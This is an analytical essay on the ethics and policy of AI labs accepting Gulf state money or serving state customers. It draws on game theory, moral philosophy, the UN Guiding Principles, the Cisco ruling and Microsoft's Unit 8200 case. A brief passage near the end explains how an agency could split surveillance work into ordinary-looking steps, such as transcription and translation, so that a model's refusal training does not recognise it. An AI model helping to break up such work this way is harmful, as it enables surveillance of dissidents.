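To estimate p, a company would need to know how many rivals have the chips, staff and export permissions for the deal, and how much each wants it. Suppose there are four, and each would independently accept with probability one third. Then p, the chance that at least one accepts, is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 0.8. If a public refusal made the others more cautious and lowered each one's probability from one third to one fifth, p would fall to 0.59 and refusing would avert 41 units instead of 20. To estimate W, the company could look at the safeguards its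 rivals have accepted in similar deals.

Whether a refusal changes the outcome also depends on the type of harm. Anthropic rejected Saudi money in 2024. In February 2026 Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, put $3 billion into xAI, according to Huxiu. Anthropic's refusal didn't keep Saudi Arabia out of the frontier labs, but it kept the country from gaining influence over Anthropic, which it couldn't buy from a rival. A refusal to analyse police files is easier to get around, because the police need only one capable supplier.

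### How well people judge whether they are replaceable

A company has several reasons to overestimate p. Its executives want the deal, and much of what they hear about their rivals comes from a sponsor who gains by exaggerating the competition. If p is 0.6 but the company believes it is 0.8, the company will think that refusing averts half as much harm as it really does. The mistake is hard to correct later, because once the company has accepted, its rivals never have to show what they would have done.

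In an experiment, Falk, Neuber and Szech offered people €10 each to let a healthy mouse die. When people decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, knowing that all eight mice would die if even one member took it, and 58.6% did. Every group lost all its mice. Yet people in groups overestimated the chance that their own refusal would save the mice. The median member saw a 10% chance that all seven others would refuse, but based on the choices people made, the chance was about 0.2%.

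Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, ran a market in which each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. When any trader could take over the trades that others refused, 83% tried to trade for a gain of €0.20 split with a partner. Only 9% of the same people would cancel a donation for €0.20 when deciding alone. Traders and spectators with no money at stake made similar guesses about how many others would trade, so the traders were not simply deceiving themselves. Afterwards, though, the traders underestimated how much other participants cared about the vaccines.

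Self-interest therefore doesn't always inflate p, at least when the rules are clear and nobody is trying to mislead the players. Executives negotiating in secret have much more room to misjudge it. The experiments also suggest that the replaceability argument can make itself true, a problem that better estimates would not solve. If every lab accepts because it expects the others to, each is right about the others, even if all of them would have refused if deciding alone. A shared standard may help, since Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, found evidence consistent with a clear social norm limiting the use of replaceability as an excuse.

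### Why each company accepts

A game with two companies shows how this happens. Each company chooses whether to accept a sponsor's money. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff, and higher numbers are better.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A accepts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refuses, A gets 4 by accepting and 3 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets 2 by accepting and 1 by refusing. A therefore does better by accepting whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. Both accept and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it matches Amodei's complaint that companies were in a "race to the bottom" because no central authority had blocked Gulf data centres.

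A shared rule can solve the problem. Suppose a government imposed a penalty worth 2 on any company that accepted. If the other company refused, a company would get 2 by accepting and 3 by refusing. If the other company accepted, it would get 0 by accepting and 1 by refusing. Both would therefore refuse and get 3, and neither would pay the penalty.

Companies might also manage without a government if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each refuses until the other accepts, and then accepts for ever. A company that breaks the understanding gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, refusing pays when

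3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d/(1 − d),

which works out as d ≥ 1/2. Labs that think the next two years will decide who leads in AI may care too little about later rounds for this to work. They would also have to find out about each other's deals, and competition law might restrict an agreement between them.

The payoffs are assumptions, and the result depends on them. If other investors would readily replace the sponsor's money, a company that refused alone might get 2.5 instead of 1, and refusing would then be its best response to a rival that accepted. A company that thinks the deal is good for the world faces no dilemma. The payoffs also don't measure the effects on the sponsor's citizens, who may suffer whether the companies get 2 or 3. A rule for American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

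### Favouring a ban, then accepting the money

The game supports Amodei's view that a company can want a ban and still take the money once the ban has failed, without contradicting itself. The company can prefer that it and its rival both refuse, but still do better by accepting if its rival has accepted.

But a company can be consistent and still be wrong. Most people would blame a factory owner who employed children until child labour was banned, even if he had campaigned for the ban.

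Amodei's defence also depends on the company still wanting the ban. The company could show that it does by publicly promising to refuse Gulf money if named rivals did too. It would lose little if the rivals ignored the promise, and making it would bring the company closer to the outcome it says it prefers. A company that made no such offer, or stopped lobbying for the ban after it was paid, would look less sincere. Accepting the money also makes a ban less likely, because a company with Gulf shareholders has something to lose if the ban passes.

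### Glover, Parfit and Williams

Philosophers have argued about replaceability since at least the 1970s. Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003) includes the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would do it anyway. Glover observes that the same excuse would cover a hired killer, since someone can always be found for that job too. Yet he thinks the argument is hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as he does.

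Glover's main reply is that refusing has side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can do something useful instead, may slightly change what colleagues think of such work, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that these effects may be too small to settle the matter for an obscure scientist with a family to feed, but they could be very large for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. A frontier lab is much more like Russell, because newspapers report whose money it takes and other companies notice. If accusations of hypocrisy make Amodei's warnings about authoritarian AI less persuasive, that is a drawback of the deal, even if the accusations are unfair.

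Glover treats the claim that one's contribution is too small to matter as a separate argument. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm. By the same reasoning, if ten companies did business with a government and their combined business persuaded Washington to ignore that government's abuses, each company would bear part of the responsibility, although none could have changed American policy alone.

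Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) partly supports the replaceability argument. Four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform, and a fifth person is available. The fifth would do better to go elsewhere and save ten people, since the miners will survive anyway, even though dividing the lives equally among five rescuers would credit each with saving 20. Such a choice should depend on the difference one makes, which the formula above measures.

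Parfit then shows where this reasoning fails. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, so judging each act alone would absurdly imply that neither did wrong. Parfit says an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. This applies to two labs that both accept a sponsor's money when either deal alone would have served the sponsor's purposes. It applies less clearly when one lab accepts and its rival is waiting, because the rival has not yet done anything.

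He also warns against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. Even if a company were 99% sure that a rival would step in, refusing would still have a 1% chance of sparing ten million people from effective mass surveillance, which on average equals sparing 100,000. A high p therefore doesn't settle the question by itself.

Bernard Williams rejects the idea that calculating the outcomes could settle whether to refuse. In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), George, an unemployed chemist with small children, is offered work on chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a keener man will get the job and advance the research faster. Williams thinks a utilitarian, who judges acts only by their effect on total welfare, would have to say that George should obviously accept. Williams doubts that this is obvious, or even right, because each of us is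 specially responsible for our own actions. People who must always adjust their actions to what others would otherwise do can lose touch with their deepest commitments, which Williams calls a loss of integrity.

Glover replies that refusing to take part in wrongdoing can be self-indulgent if other people suffer as a result. He also thinks Williams's view relies on a doubtful distinction between doing harm and deliberately allowing it. The reply has some force in George's case, because the keener man would do more damage.

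The objection from integrity seems stronger for an engineer than for a company. An engineer who would hate the work has a good reason to leave even if somebody else takes over. A company's directors are deciding mainly about risks to other people, so they should give more weight to the results. Williams sets aside the example George would give to others because George has no public role. A leading lab has one, so its directors must consider the example they give.

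### If the United States refuses, will China supply?

Governments use the replaceability argument too. American supporters of Gulf deals often warn that China will supply whatever the United States withholds. In 2026, this is true of chips only in small quantities.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them this year, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its total output is equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would therefore provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei will make two million chips in 2026 but still puts the figure at 4%, and expects it to fall to 2% in 2027.

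The table compares Huawei's output with the needs of projects described earlier. The figure for the full gigawatt is extrapolated from the first 200 megawatts, assuming the same computing power per watt.

| Project | H100 equivalents | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Reading everything ten million people say and write, with a small model | 60 | Under 0.01% |
| The same, with a model fifty times as large | 3,000 | 0.3% |
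| First 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE | 253,000 | 29% |
| Stargate UAE's full gigawatt | About 1.3 million | About 144% |

China could therefore easily supply enough chips for a surveillance system, but it could not replace all of Stargate UAE even by exporting every chip Huawei makes in a year. Chinese companies also want those chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that demand has raised the price of one of the chips by about 20%, and that DeepSeek runs its service on Huawei hardware.

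The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The gap matters less for running finished models, which often depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed. By Epoch AI's rough price estimates, one of Huawei's new chips offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

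Finished models are much easier to replace than chips. Anyone can download the weights of many Chinese models, and Humain has reportedly built its own model on one from MiniMax. If Americans refused to sell a Gulf government access to ChatGPT, it could therefore still get a capable model, but it might not get the best one or the engineers who adapt it.

Gulf money could also go to China, but the known sums so far are small. Huxiu reports that the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority put $65 million into MiniMax's stock market listing, and that a Saudi Aramco fund invested 213 million yuan, about $30 million, in another Chinese lab, Zhipu. Zhipu's market value in September was about $46 billion, so it could hardly absorb the tens of billions that Gulf funds have available to invest.

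The United States can therefore ask for more before China becomes a realistic alternative for large projects. The Emirati officials whom CSIS researchers met in late 2024 seemed to recognise this. One said the UAE had put "all our eggs in one basket". G42 told the researchers that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although much of it had already lost value. But CSIS also found that G42's holdings in Chinese companies had reportedly moved to Lunate, another fund that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees, and that the state telecoms company e& had kept working with Huawei. The UAE evidently wants to keep China as an alternative, even if China can't yet match the American offer.

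### Google in China

Defenders of a deal can also argue that engagement will make an authoritarian state more open. Google tested this idea in China in January 2006, when it launched google.cn, a search engine that left out results the government had banned. The company argued that censored search was better for Chinese users than a slow and often blocked foreign service. It told users when it had removed results, and kept Gmail off servers in China so that the police there could not demand people's emails.

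The notices were an improvement for users, but the government did not loosen its controls. It blocked YouTube in March 2009, then Facebook and Twitter in July. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the emails of human rights activists. It said it would stop censoring its search results, and in March it redirected Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, whose results the authorities then filtered. Baidu, a Chinese company that had always censored its results, gained most of the users Google lost.

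Google thus proved largely replaceable in search. Its departure did not end censorship, and many people switched to Baidu. But leaving did end Google's own part in the censorship and the risk that it would accept stricter demands to protect a growing business. Four years as a major search company had not given Google enough influence to stop controls from tightening, though we cannot tell from this case whether they would have tightened even more had Google not been there.

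Google later considered returning to China. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a secret Google project to build a censored search app there. According to its reports, a prototype blocked phrases such as "human rights" and "student protest" and linked searches to users' phone numbers. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project. The reported design was worse for users than google.cn had been, so the earlier engagement had not secured Google better terms. The protest also shows that a company's staff can make a deal harder to pursue even when its executives want it.

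American pressure on the UAE has been more successful, but it concerned Chinese equipment and investments, which Abu Dhabi could give up without losing any control over its own people. A ruler has much more reason to resist a demand to release dissidents or stop reading private messages. Engagement may still win such concessions from a government that badly needs something only one supplier can offer, and in 2026 large numbers of advanced chips come closest to that. Neither Google's experience nor the Gulf deals provide an example of such a concession.

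### Whether a safer lab needs the money

Amodei argued for Gulf investment on the grounds that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. His reasoning draws on a common argument among AI companies that a careful lab must keep up with the leaders, or less careful ones will set the standards and build the most powerful systems. This argument has the same structure as George's dilemma, with a rival lab in place of the keener chemist.

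Any lab can justify taking the money by saying it is safer than its rivals. OpenAI's founders set it up to make AGI benefit humanity, and Elon Musk has presented xAI as a safer alternative to its rivals. MGX owns shares in both, and in Anthropic. At most one of the three can be the safest, so at least two would be wrong to use this justification. A lab's own belief that it is safer is therefore weak evidence. Outsiders can learn more from what it has given up for safety, such as revenue or an earlier release. Anthropic, for example, refused to drop its limits on military use even though it risked losing the Pentagon as a customer.

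Even a lab that really is safer should count only the difference the money makes. Suppose its presence at the frontier would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and Gulf money would raise its chance of staying there from 85% to 90%. The money would then reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points, not a full point. That could still be worth a great deal, because a catastrophe might kill millions of people.

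But the benefit disappears if the money makes the lab even slightly less careful. If dependence on the investor reduced the lab's safety advantage by a tenth, the expected reduction in risk would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 points, compared with 0.85 without the money. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that a small loss of independence can outweigh a small gain in competitiveness.

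Taken literally, the argument would also justify accepting money from any government. When WIRED reported on Amodei's memo in July 2025, Anthropic had not said whether it would still refuse Saudi money.

A lab that defends a deal by saying a rival would otherwise take the money should also ask whether another investor would supply it. In July 2025 Anthropic had some reason to fear that none would, since it was much smaller then and expected to need enormous sums. By its listing in November 2026 it had far more willing investors than it needed, so it could no longer plausibly claim to need Gulf money to stay at the frontier.

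## A company's responsibility for what its state partner does

A company that accepts a state's money or business may share the blame when that state does wrong. Critics of Gulf deals often complain at once that the company makes a bad ruler richer, makes him look respectable, and helps him commit a particular wrong. Each complaint can be true without the others. Someone who buys a dictator's oil enriches him but doesn't help him arrest anyone. A chief executive who appears beside him at a conference lends him respectability without paying him. A contractor who secretly writes software for his political police helps them make arrests but does nothing for his reputation.

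### Money from rulers who do not answer to their people

In *Blood Oil* (2016), the philosopher Leif Wenar makes the fullest case against enriching such rulers. He starts from the principle, which most governments have accepted by treaty, that a country's natural resources belong to its people. A ruler may therefore sell the oil only if the people authorise him to, and they can't do that unless they can find out where the money goes and object without fear of prison. Otherwise the ruler is selling something that isn't his, and a foreign buyer is like someone who buys stolen goods. But courts in importing countries treat whoever controls the wells as the owner of the oil.

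Wenar writes about buyers of oil, but much of the money in Gulf sovereign wealth funds came from selling oil and gas. By his reasoning, a lab that accepts this money is taking money that belongs to people who never agreed to the investment. The objection is weaker for shares than for oil, because a fund that buys shares still holds something valuable, while a country that sells its oil no longer has it. Emiratis may eventually benefit from MGX's gain on Anthropic. Many may approve of the investment, but those who disapprove have no safe way to stop it.

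Wenar's main remedy is for importing countries to outlaw purchases from regimes that fall below a minimum standard of accountability. Someone could therefore accept his argument and conclude that the United States should bar Gulf funds from its AI labs, without deciding whether Anthropic should have refused them while accepting them was legal.

### Helping with a particular wrong

*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor with experience of humanitarian work, and the philosopher Robert Goodin, defines an accomplice as someone who knowingly and voluntarily contributes to a wrong that somebody else commits. On their account, the help need not have been decisive, as long as it might have been. People who should have known what they were helping with cannot plead ignorance. An accomplice deserves more blame if the wrong is grave, the help was central to it, or the accomplice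 shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

Lepora and Goodin distinguish complicity from associating with wrongdoers or condoning what they do, neither of which has to contribute to the wrong. A company that makes a ruler look respectable is usually only associating with him or condoning his actions, but it could become complicit if, for example, its praise persuaded other governments to drop an inquiry into his prisons.

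They also think complicity can be the right choice. In 1994 aid agencies fed Rwandan refugees in camps in Zaire that organisers of the genocide controlled. The food helped the killers to regroup, but without it the refugees would have gone hungry. Some agencies left. Those that stayed were contributing to something bad, but they could justify staying if they did enough good.

These distinctions lead to different judgments of three kinds of deal. In the first, a state fund owns shares in an AI company but has no board seat and asks for nothing. The company lends the fund some prestige and enriches it if the shares rise. But the company contributes almost nothing to any particular arrest, because the government already has far more money than its police need. The strongest objections to this deal are therefore Wenar's and the loss of independence that Amodei feared, rather than complicity.

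Another company sells a general model to an interior ministry that issues driving licences and also runs the prisons. The company does nothing wrong if clerks use the model to answer questions about licences. This may free some staff for police work, but ordinary office equipment can do the same, and few people would call its suppliers complicit. If officers use the same account to summarise informers' reports on a banned group, however, the company is contributing to repression. It could hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen this, since everyone knows what the ministry does. Its blame would depend largely on whether it asked which departments would use the model, and for what.

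A company that builds a tool to find dissidents has the weakest defence, because its help is central and the wrong is the whole purpose of the product. Developers who privately dislike that purpose are less blameworthy than enthusiasts, but they are still accomplices. If a rival would otherwise have built the tool, refusing might have saved few people, but the developers still contributed to what happened.

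### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They are not a treaty, and nobody can sue a company merely for ignoring them. But many large companies have adopted them, including Microsoft, which says in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that its human rights programme is aligned with them. The principles sort a company's involvement in harm into three categories, each with different responsibilities.

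| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | It secretly reads users' private messages and sells what it learns | Stop, and compensate or otherwise help the victims |
| It contributes to the harm | It adapts a model so that a ministry can identify critics | Stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm, and help to compensate the victims |
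| Its product is directly linked to the harm through a business relationship | A ministry breaks its contract by using an ordinary subscription to track a critic | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails |

A company whose product is only linked to the harm has no duty to compensate anyone, though it may choose to. When deciding whether to leave, it should consider how severe the harm is and whether leaving would hurt people. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible, though torture is severe even if there is only one victim.

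A company can go from being linked to abuse to contributing to it without changing its product. In 2017, the UN human rights office advised that a bank could eventually count as contributing if it knew its services were linked to continuing abuse and failed over time to take reasonable steps. An AI company would be in a similar position if it learned that a ministry was tracking critics and renewed the contract anyway.

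Local law may also require a company to violate human rights. Principle 23, which the Oversight Board applies to AI companies, tells companies to obey the law but to "seek ways to honor" human rights when the two conflict. If police demand a user's conversations, a company can insist on a written order, interpret it narrowly, challenge it in court and tell the user if the law permits. These steps achieve little where judges answer to the ruler. A company has more options before it enters the country, when it can decide to store no conversations there, as Google did with Gmail in China. The principles also ask companies to treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as seriously as the risk of breaking the law, so a company that could not avoid contributing to them might have to leave.

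The principles require little of a company with a state investor. They cover harm connected to a company's own activities, products or services, and Abu Dhabi's shares in Anthropic do not connect Claude to an arrest in Abu Dhabi. They place more responsibility on the shareholder. If Anthropic's products harmed people, MGX would be expected to use its leverage as an investor to reduce the harm. Anthropic's responsibility would grow if its investor's affiliates used Claude for surveillance, or if it relaxed its rules to please the investor. Otherwise, people who object to enriching an authoritarian ruler need other arguments, such as Wenar's.

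A company has more duties when the state is its customer. Before signing, it should find out which officials will use the model, what records they will feed into it and whom its use might harm. It should also consult the people at risk, which in a country that jails critics may mean talking to exiles. After signing, it should keep checking, because a government can extend a model from one task to another. OpenAI's pilot with food import permits in Abu Dhabi needs much less scrutiny than a contract with the police would.

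### The Falun Gong suit against Cisco

In 2011 members of Falun Gong sued Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, over its alleged role in the Golden Shield, China's system for monitoring the internet. They said Cisco's engineers in San Jose, California, had designed technology to identify believers from their online activity, and that its marketing materials promised to help with the campaign against Falun Gong. According to a brief quoted in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026), officers poured ice water on one plaintiff and confronted him with traces of his emails and of a website he had created anonymously.

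Cisco has denied wrongdoing, and no trial ever tested these claims. The courts assumed they were true to decide whether the suit could go ahead. If they are true, Cisco's conduct comes close to the worst kind of complicity that Lepora and Goodin describe, because the company knowingly gave central help with a grave wrong and adopted the persecutors' language to win the contract.

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners bring certain claims in American federal courts over violations of international law. On 23 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ended the suit in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the statute lets courts hear cases but does not let them create new rights to sue. She wrote that only Congress may do that, partly because such cases affect foreign policy. A lower-court judge had pointed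 out that holding Cisco liable would require a finding that China's Communist Party and security ministry had broken international law.

The majority left open only claims over three offences that the jurist William Blackstone listed in the eighteenth century: piracy, violations of safe conduct and infringements of ambassadors' rights. One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under a 1991 law against torture. The justices held, eight to one, that this law covers people who subject someone to torture but not those who assist, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) explains. The justices did not decide whether Cisco had helped to persecute anyone.

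Cope (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Deals Final Blow to Corporate Human Rights Accountability* that the ruling prevents victims from using the 1789 statute against technology companies that aid abuses unless Congress passes a new law. Earlier rulings had already weakened the statute. Since 2018 nobody had been able to use it against a foreign corporation such as G42. Scheffer counts only 52 successes in about 300 suits by 2022. But Barrett acknowledged that many other plaintiffs had obtained large settlements, so the statute probably made some companies more careful.

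The ruling has already affected another case. In 2024 a Virginia jury ordered CACI, an American military contractor, to pay $42 million to three Iraqis for its role in their torture at Abu Ghraib prison. An appeals court overturned the verdict because of the Cisco decision, and on 30 November the men asked the Supreme Court to restore it. Their lawyers argue in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) that the ruling still allows cases like theirs.

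Scheffer, who had joined a brief supporting the Falun Gong plaintiffs, wrote that the Court had "effectively cleared the way" for American companies to assist repressive governments. This somewhat overstates the ruling's effect, since he also notes that victims can still sue in state and foreign courts. Just Security's *Seeking Justice the Day After SCOTUS Killed the Alien Tort Statute* describes several such attempts. In 2024 a Florida jury applied Colombian law and ordered the fruit company Chiquita to pay $38 million for enabling atrocities in Colombia. In 2025 a New York jury applied Swiss law and ordered the bank BNP Paribas to pay $20 million over atrocities in Sudan. Both companies are appealing. Swedish prosecutors have tried the oil company Lundin over alleged complicity in war crimes in Sudan, and a verdict is expected by the end of 2026.

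These cases are expensive because lawyers have to learn a different body of law for each one. None of them involved software, and a victim of AI surveillance would also have to prove that a particular system led to the arrest. That was hard even for the Russian protester whom Moscow's cameras apparently identified. A company that sold a general model to a ministry was never very likely to lose such a case. The ruling matters most for companies that build tools for repression, since evidence of what they knew is most likely to exist.

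### What usage policies forbid

Victims can rarely sue under an AI company's usage policy, but the company can enforce it by ending a customer's access. The main developers' policies restrict surveillance in different ways.

| Company | Restrictions on surveillance | Room for government use |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilians; customers must have human oversight and access controls | Sells to defence ministries under these terms |
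| OpenAI, October 2025 | No live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement; no social scoring; no predicting crime solely from personal traits | National security and intelligence work needs OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | No tracking of people's location or communications without consent; no predictive policing; no finding content for a government to censor | Anthropic can change some restrictions for selected government agencies |
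| Google, December 2024 | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent | No general exception for governments |

Whom a company's usage policy protects depends largely on its wording. A ban on mass surveillance may not protect an activist who is targeted individually, such as Ahmed Mansoor in the UAE, but Anthropic's and Google's bans on tracking people without consent would. Read literally, those bans also forbid a detective to follow a murder suspect, which helps explain why companies negotiate exceptions with governments. Because of these exceptions, an outsider who reads only the public policy cannot tell what a particular ministry is allowed to do.

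The Oversight Board notes that many developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also tell users not to break local laws. In a country that punishes criticism of the ruler, this rule counts against a dissident who wants help with a leaflet, but not against a police officer who wants help finding its author. A company could avoid this by exempting peaceful speech that international human rights law protects.

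Companies can also rewrite their policies. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and in February 2025 it dropped that promise from its AI principles. A contract that fixes the restrictions for several years is harder to weaken quietly than a policy on a website.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has enforced such a rule against a state customer, and the case shows how hard that can be. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence branch, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The system could collect millions of calls a day, and its operators spoke of "a million calls an hour". Three sources from the unit said the data had helped to plan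 airstrikes and justify arrests, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB).

An earlier review had cleared Microsoft, partly because, according to IHRB, the best-informed employees disclosed the least to the reviewers. Some of the company's engineers in Israel had served in Unit 8200 and had worked with the unit to build a separate, secure area of Azure. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibited such use, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

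Because Microsoft promises not to read its customers' content, the investigators examined the company's accounts, emails and internal documents rather than the stored calls. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including Azure storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. On 25 September Brad Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specific storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its own privacy commitments.

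The cut-off seems to have done the unit little harm. The unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Lawfare reports that Israeli military officials told local media they had expected the cut-off and backed up the data. Microsoft still stopped its own contribution, as companies should under the Guiding Principles, and set a precedent. IHRB thinks Microsoft may have been the first large American technology company to withdraw any of its products from Israel's army since the Gaza war began.

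Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. It has promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, a review of how it handles employees' security clearances abroad, and a way for staff to report misuse anonymously. The head of Microsoft Israel and other senior staff have left, and the subsidiary now reports to Microsoft France. The company has published a short summary of the investigation but not the full findings.

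### Whether an AI company could do better

An AI company can sometimes see more than Microsoft did. When customers use a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to read their requests, which is how OpenAI caught users designing tools to track Uyghurs. Governments usually want more privacy. Some of the models OpenAI supplies in Abu Dhabi run on chips inside the UAE, and OpenAI has not said how much of their use it can monitor.

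Training a model to refuse surveillance work helps only if the model can recognise that work. An agency can divide it into transcribing a call, translating it and listing the people named in it. Each step looks like ordinary office work, and the model can't distinguish a call from a customer helpline from one recorded in a bugged flat.

Even good monitoring won't deter a customer that can easily do without the service. Suppose a forbidden use is worth $10 million a year to a ministry, and losing the model would cost it $50 million. The ministry has reason to obey only if its chance of being caught within the year is above 20%. If it could switch to another supplier for $5 million, it would gain from breaking the rule even if it expected to be caught. A supplier's conditions therefore work best when it has few competitors and the government doesn't value the forbidden use highly.

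A company could improve its chances of catching misuse by giving each department a separate account, letting an independent auditor inspect the records, and reserving the right to suspend service on reasonable suspicion. It also has to want to enforce its rules, and a supplier that shares its customer's aims is unlikely to look hard for misuse. IHRB contrasts Microsoft with Palantir, an American data-analysis company that openly supports Israel's military operations.

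A company is also less likely to learn that its customer has broken the rules if the customer is an authoritarian state. Microsoft learned of the problem because people in Israel's intelligence services talked to journalists, including some at two outlets that could publish in Israel itself. An Emirati officer who did the same would face a much greater risk, and no independent newspaper in the UAE could print the story.

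### What human rights groups ask for, and the case against boycotts

Human rights groups mostly ask for scrutiny rather than a complete boycott. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025) called for human rights checks with clear safeguards, and warned that without them the investment in Humain would further restrict free expression online. It also objected to looser export controls, because governments in the region have repeatedly used imported cybersecurity tools against activists and journalists.

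In May 2026 Amnesty International, Access Now and three other groups sent Microsoft a letter asking it to publish the findings of its Israeli investigation and suspend business tied to serious abuses, according to EFF, an American digital rights group that signed it. Amnesty also wants Microsoft to examine all its sales of surveillance and AI equipment to Israel. These demands seem reasonable, since Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed a problem its own review had missed.

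Opponents of boycotts reply that refusing to deal with a government also punishes people who never chose it. A model can help a doctor check a diagnosis, a child learn algebra or a migrant worker understand a contract. In Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence*, Haseeb Budhani, whose company helps build AI systems in the region, says AI could improve the lives of all Saudi citizens. The head of a political advisory firm, who asked not to be named, told the magazine that the UAE aims to make its citizens richer and give them a good life rather than to be a democracy. The UAE's record gives both comments some support, since its government has raised living standards enormously. But neither speaker can show that residents would accept surveillance in return, and people who object to it can't safely say so.

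There is a strong argument against a company refusing to serve a whole population. American sanctions on Iran, for example, long discouraged technology companies from serving ordinary Iranians. During the protests of September 2022, the US Treasury widened an exemption so that companies could offer Iranians more communication tools, while keeping the sanctions on the government. An AI company could make a similar distinction by serving the public, hospitals and schools but not the police or intelligence agencies. This would still help the government somewhat, since money saved on hospitals can pay for prisons, but the savings would make little difference to a rich state.

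The argument does not apply to every kind of deal. Turning down MGX's investment would not deny anyone in Abu Dhabi access to medicine or education, and neither would refusing to build a tool for finding dissidents. Even refusing to sell a general model would deny people less than the argument implies. Computer Weekly reports that governments across the region already run downloadable models from Meta and from Chinese developers on their own computers.

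## Whether democratic governments should fund or run AGI development

Democratic governments sponsor AI too. The third premise, that authoritarian states lack institutions to restrain their rulers, gives a company a reason to prefer democratic sponsors only if democracies have institutions that work. The United States put those institutions to a difficult test in 2026, when it blacklisted an American lab that would not let the military use its model for every lawful purpose. The importance of such a dispute depends partly on the government's role in AI, which can range from paying for computers to running the whole project.

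### Public money, public shares and public projects

A government can pay for computing and let others decide what to build with it. JUPITER, a public supercomputer that opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and roughly a tenth of the computing power planned for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. The European Commission wants public and private investors to build several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. A government that funds such machines can choose who uses them, but it does not automatically get the weights of the models that users train.

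The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, involves the American government more closely. The Department of Energy is linking its supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train models for work on problems such as fusion and new materials. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part. Trump's order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but the mission's stated aim is to speed up science, not to build AGI.

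Democratic and authoritarian governments sometimes sponsor the same project. In May 2025 Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, announced a 1.4-gigawatt AI campus near Paris with Nvidia, the French lab Mistral and Abu Dhabi's fund MGX. Through MGX, Abu Dhabi can profit from the campus and bargain over future investment. But because France is the host, Abu Dhabi gets few of the powers it will have as host of Stargate UAE.

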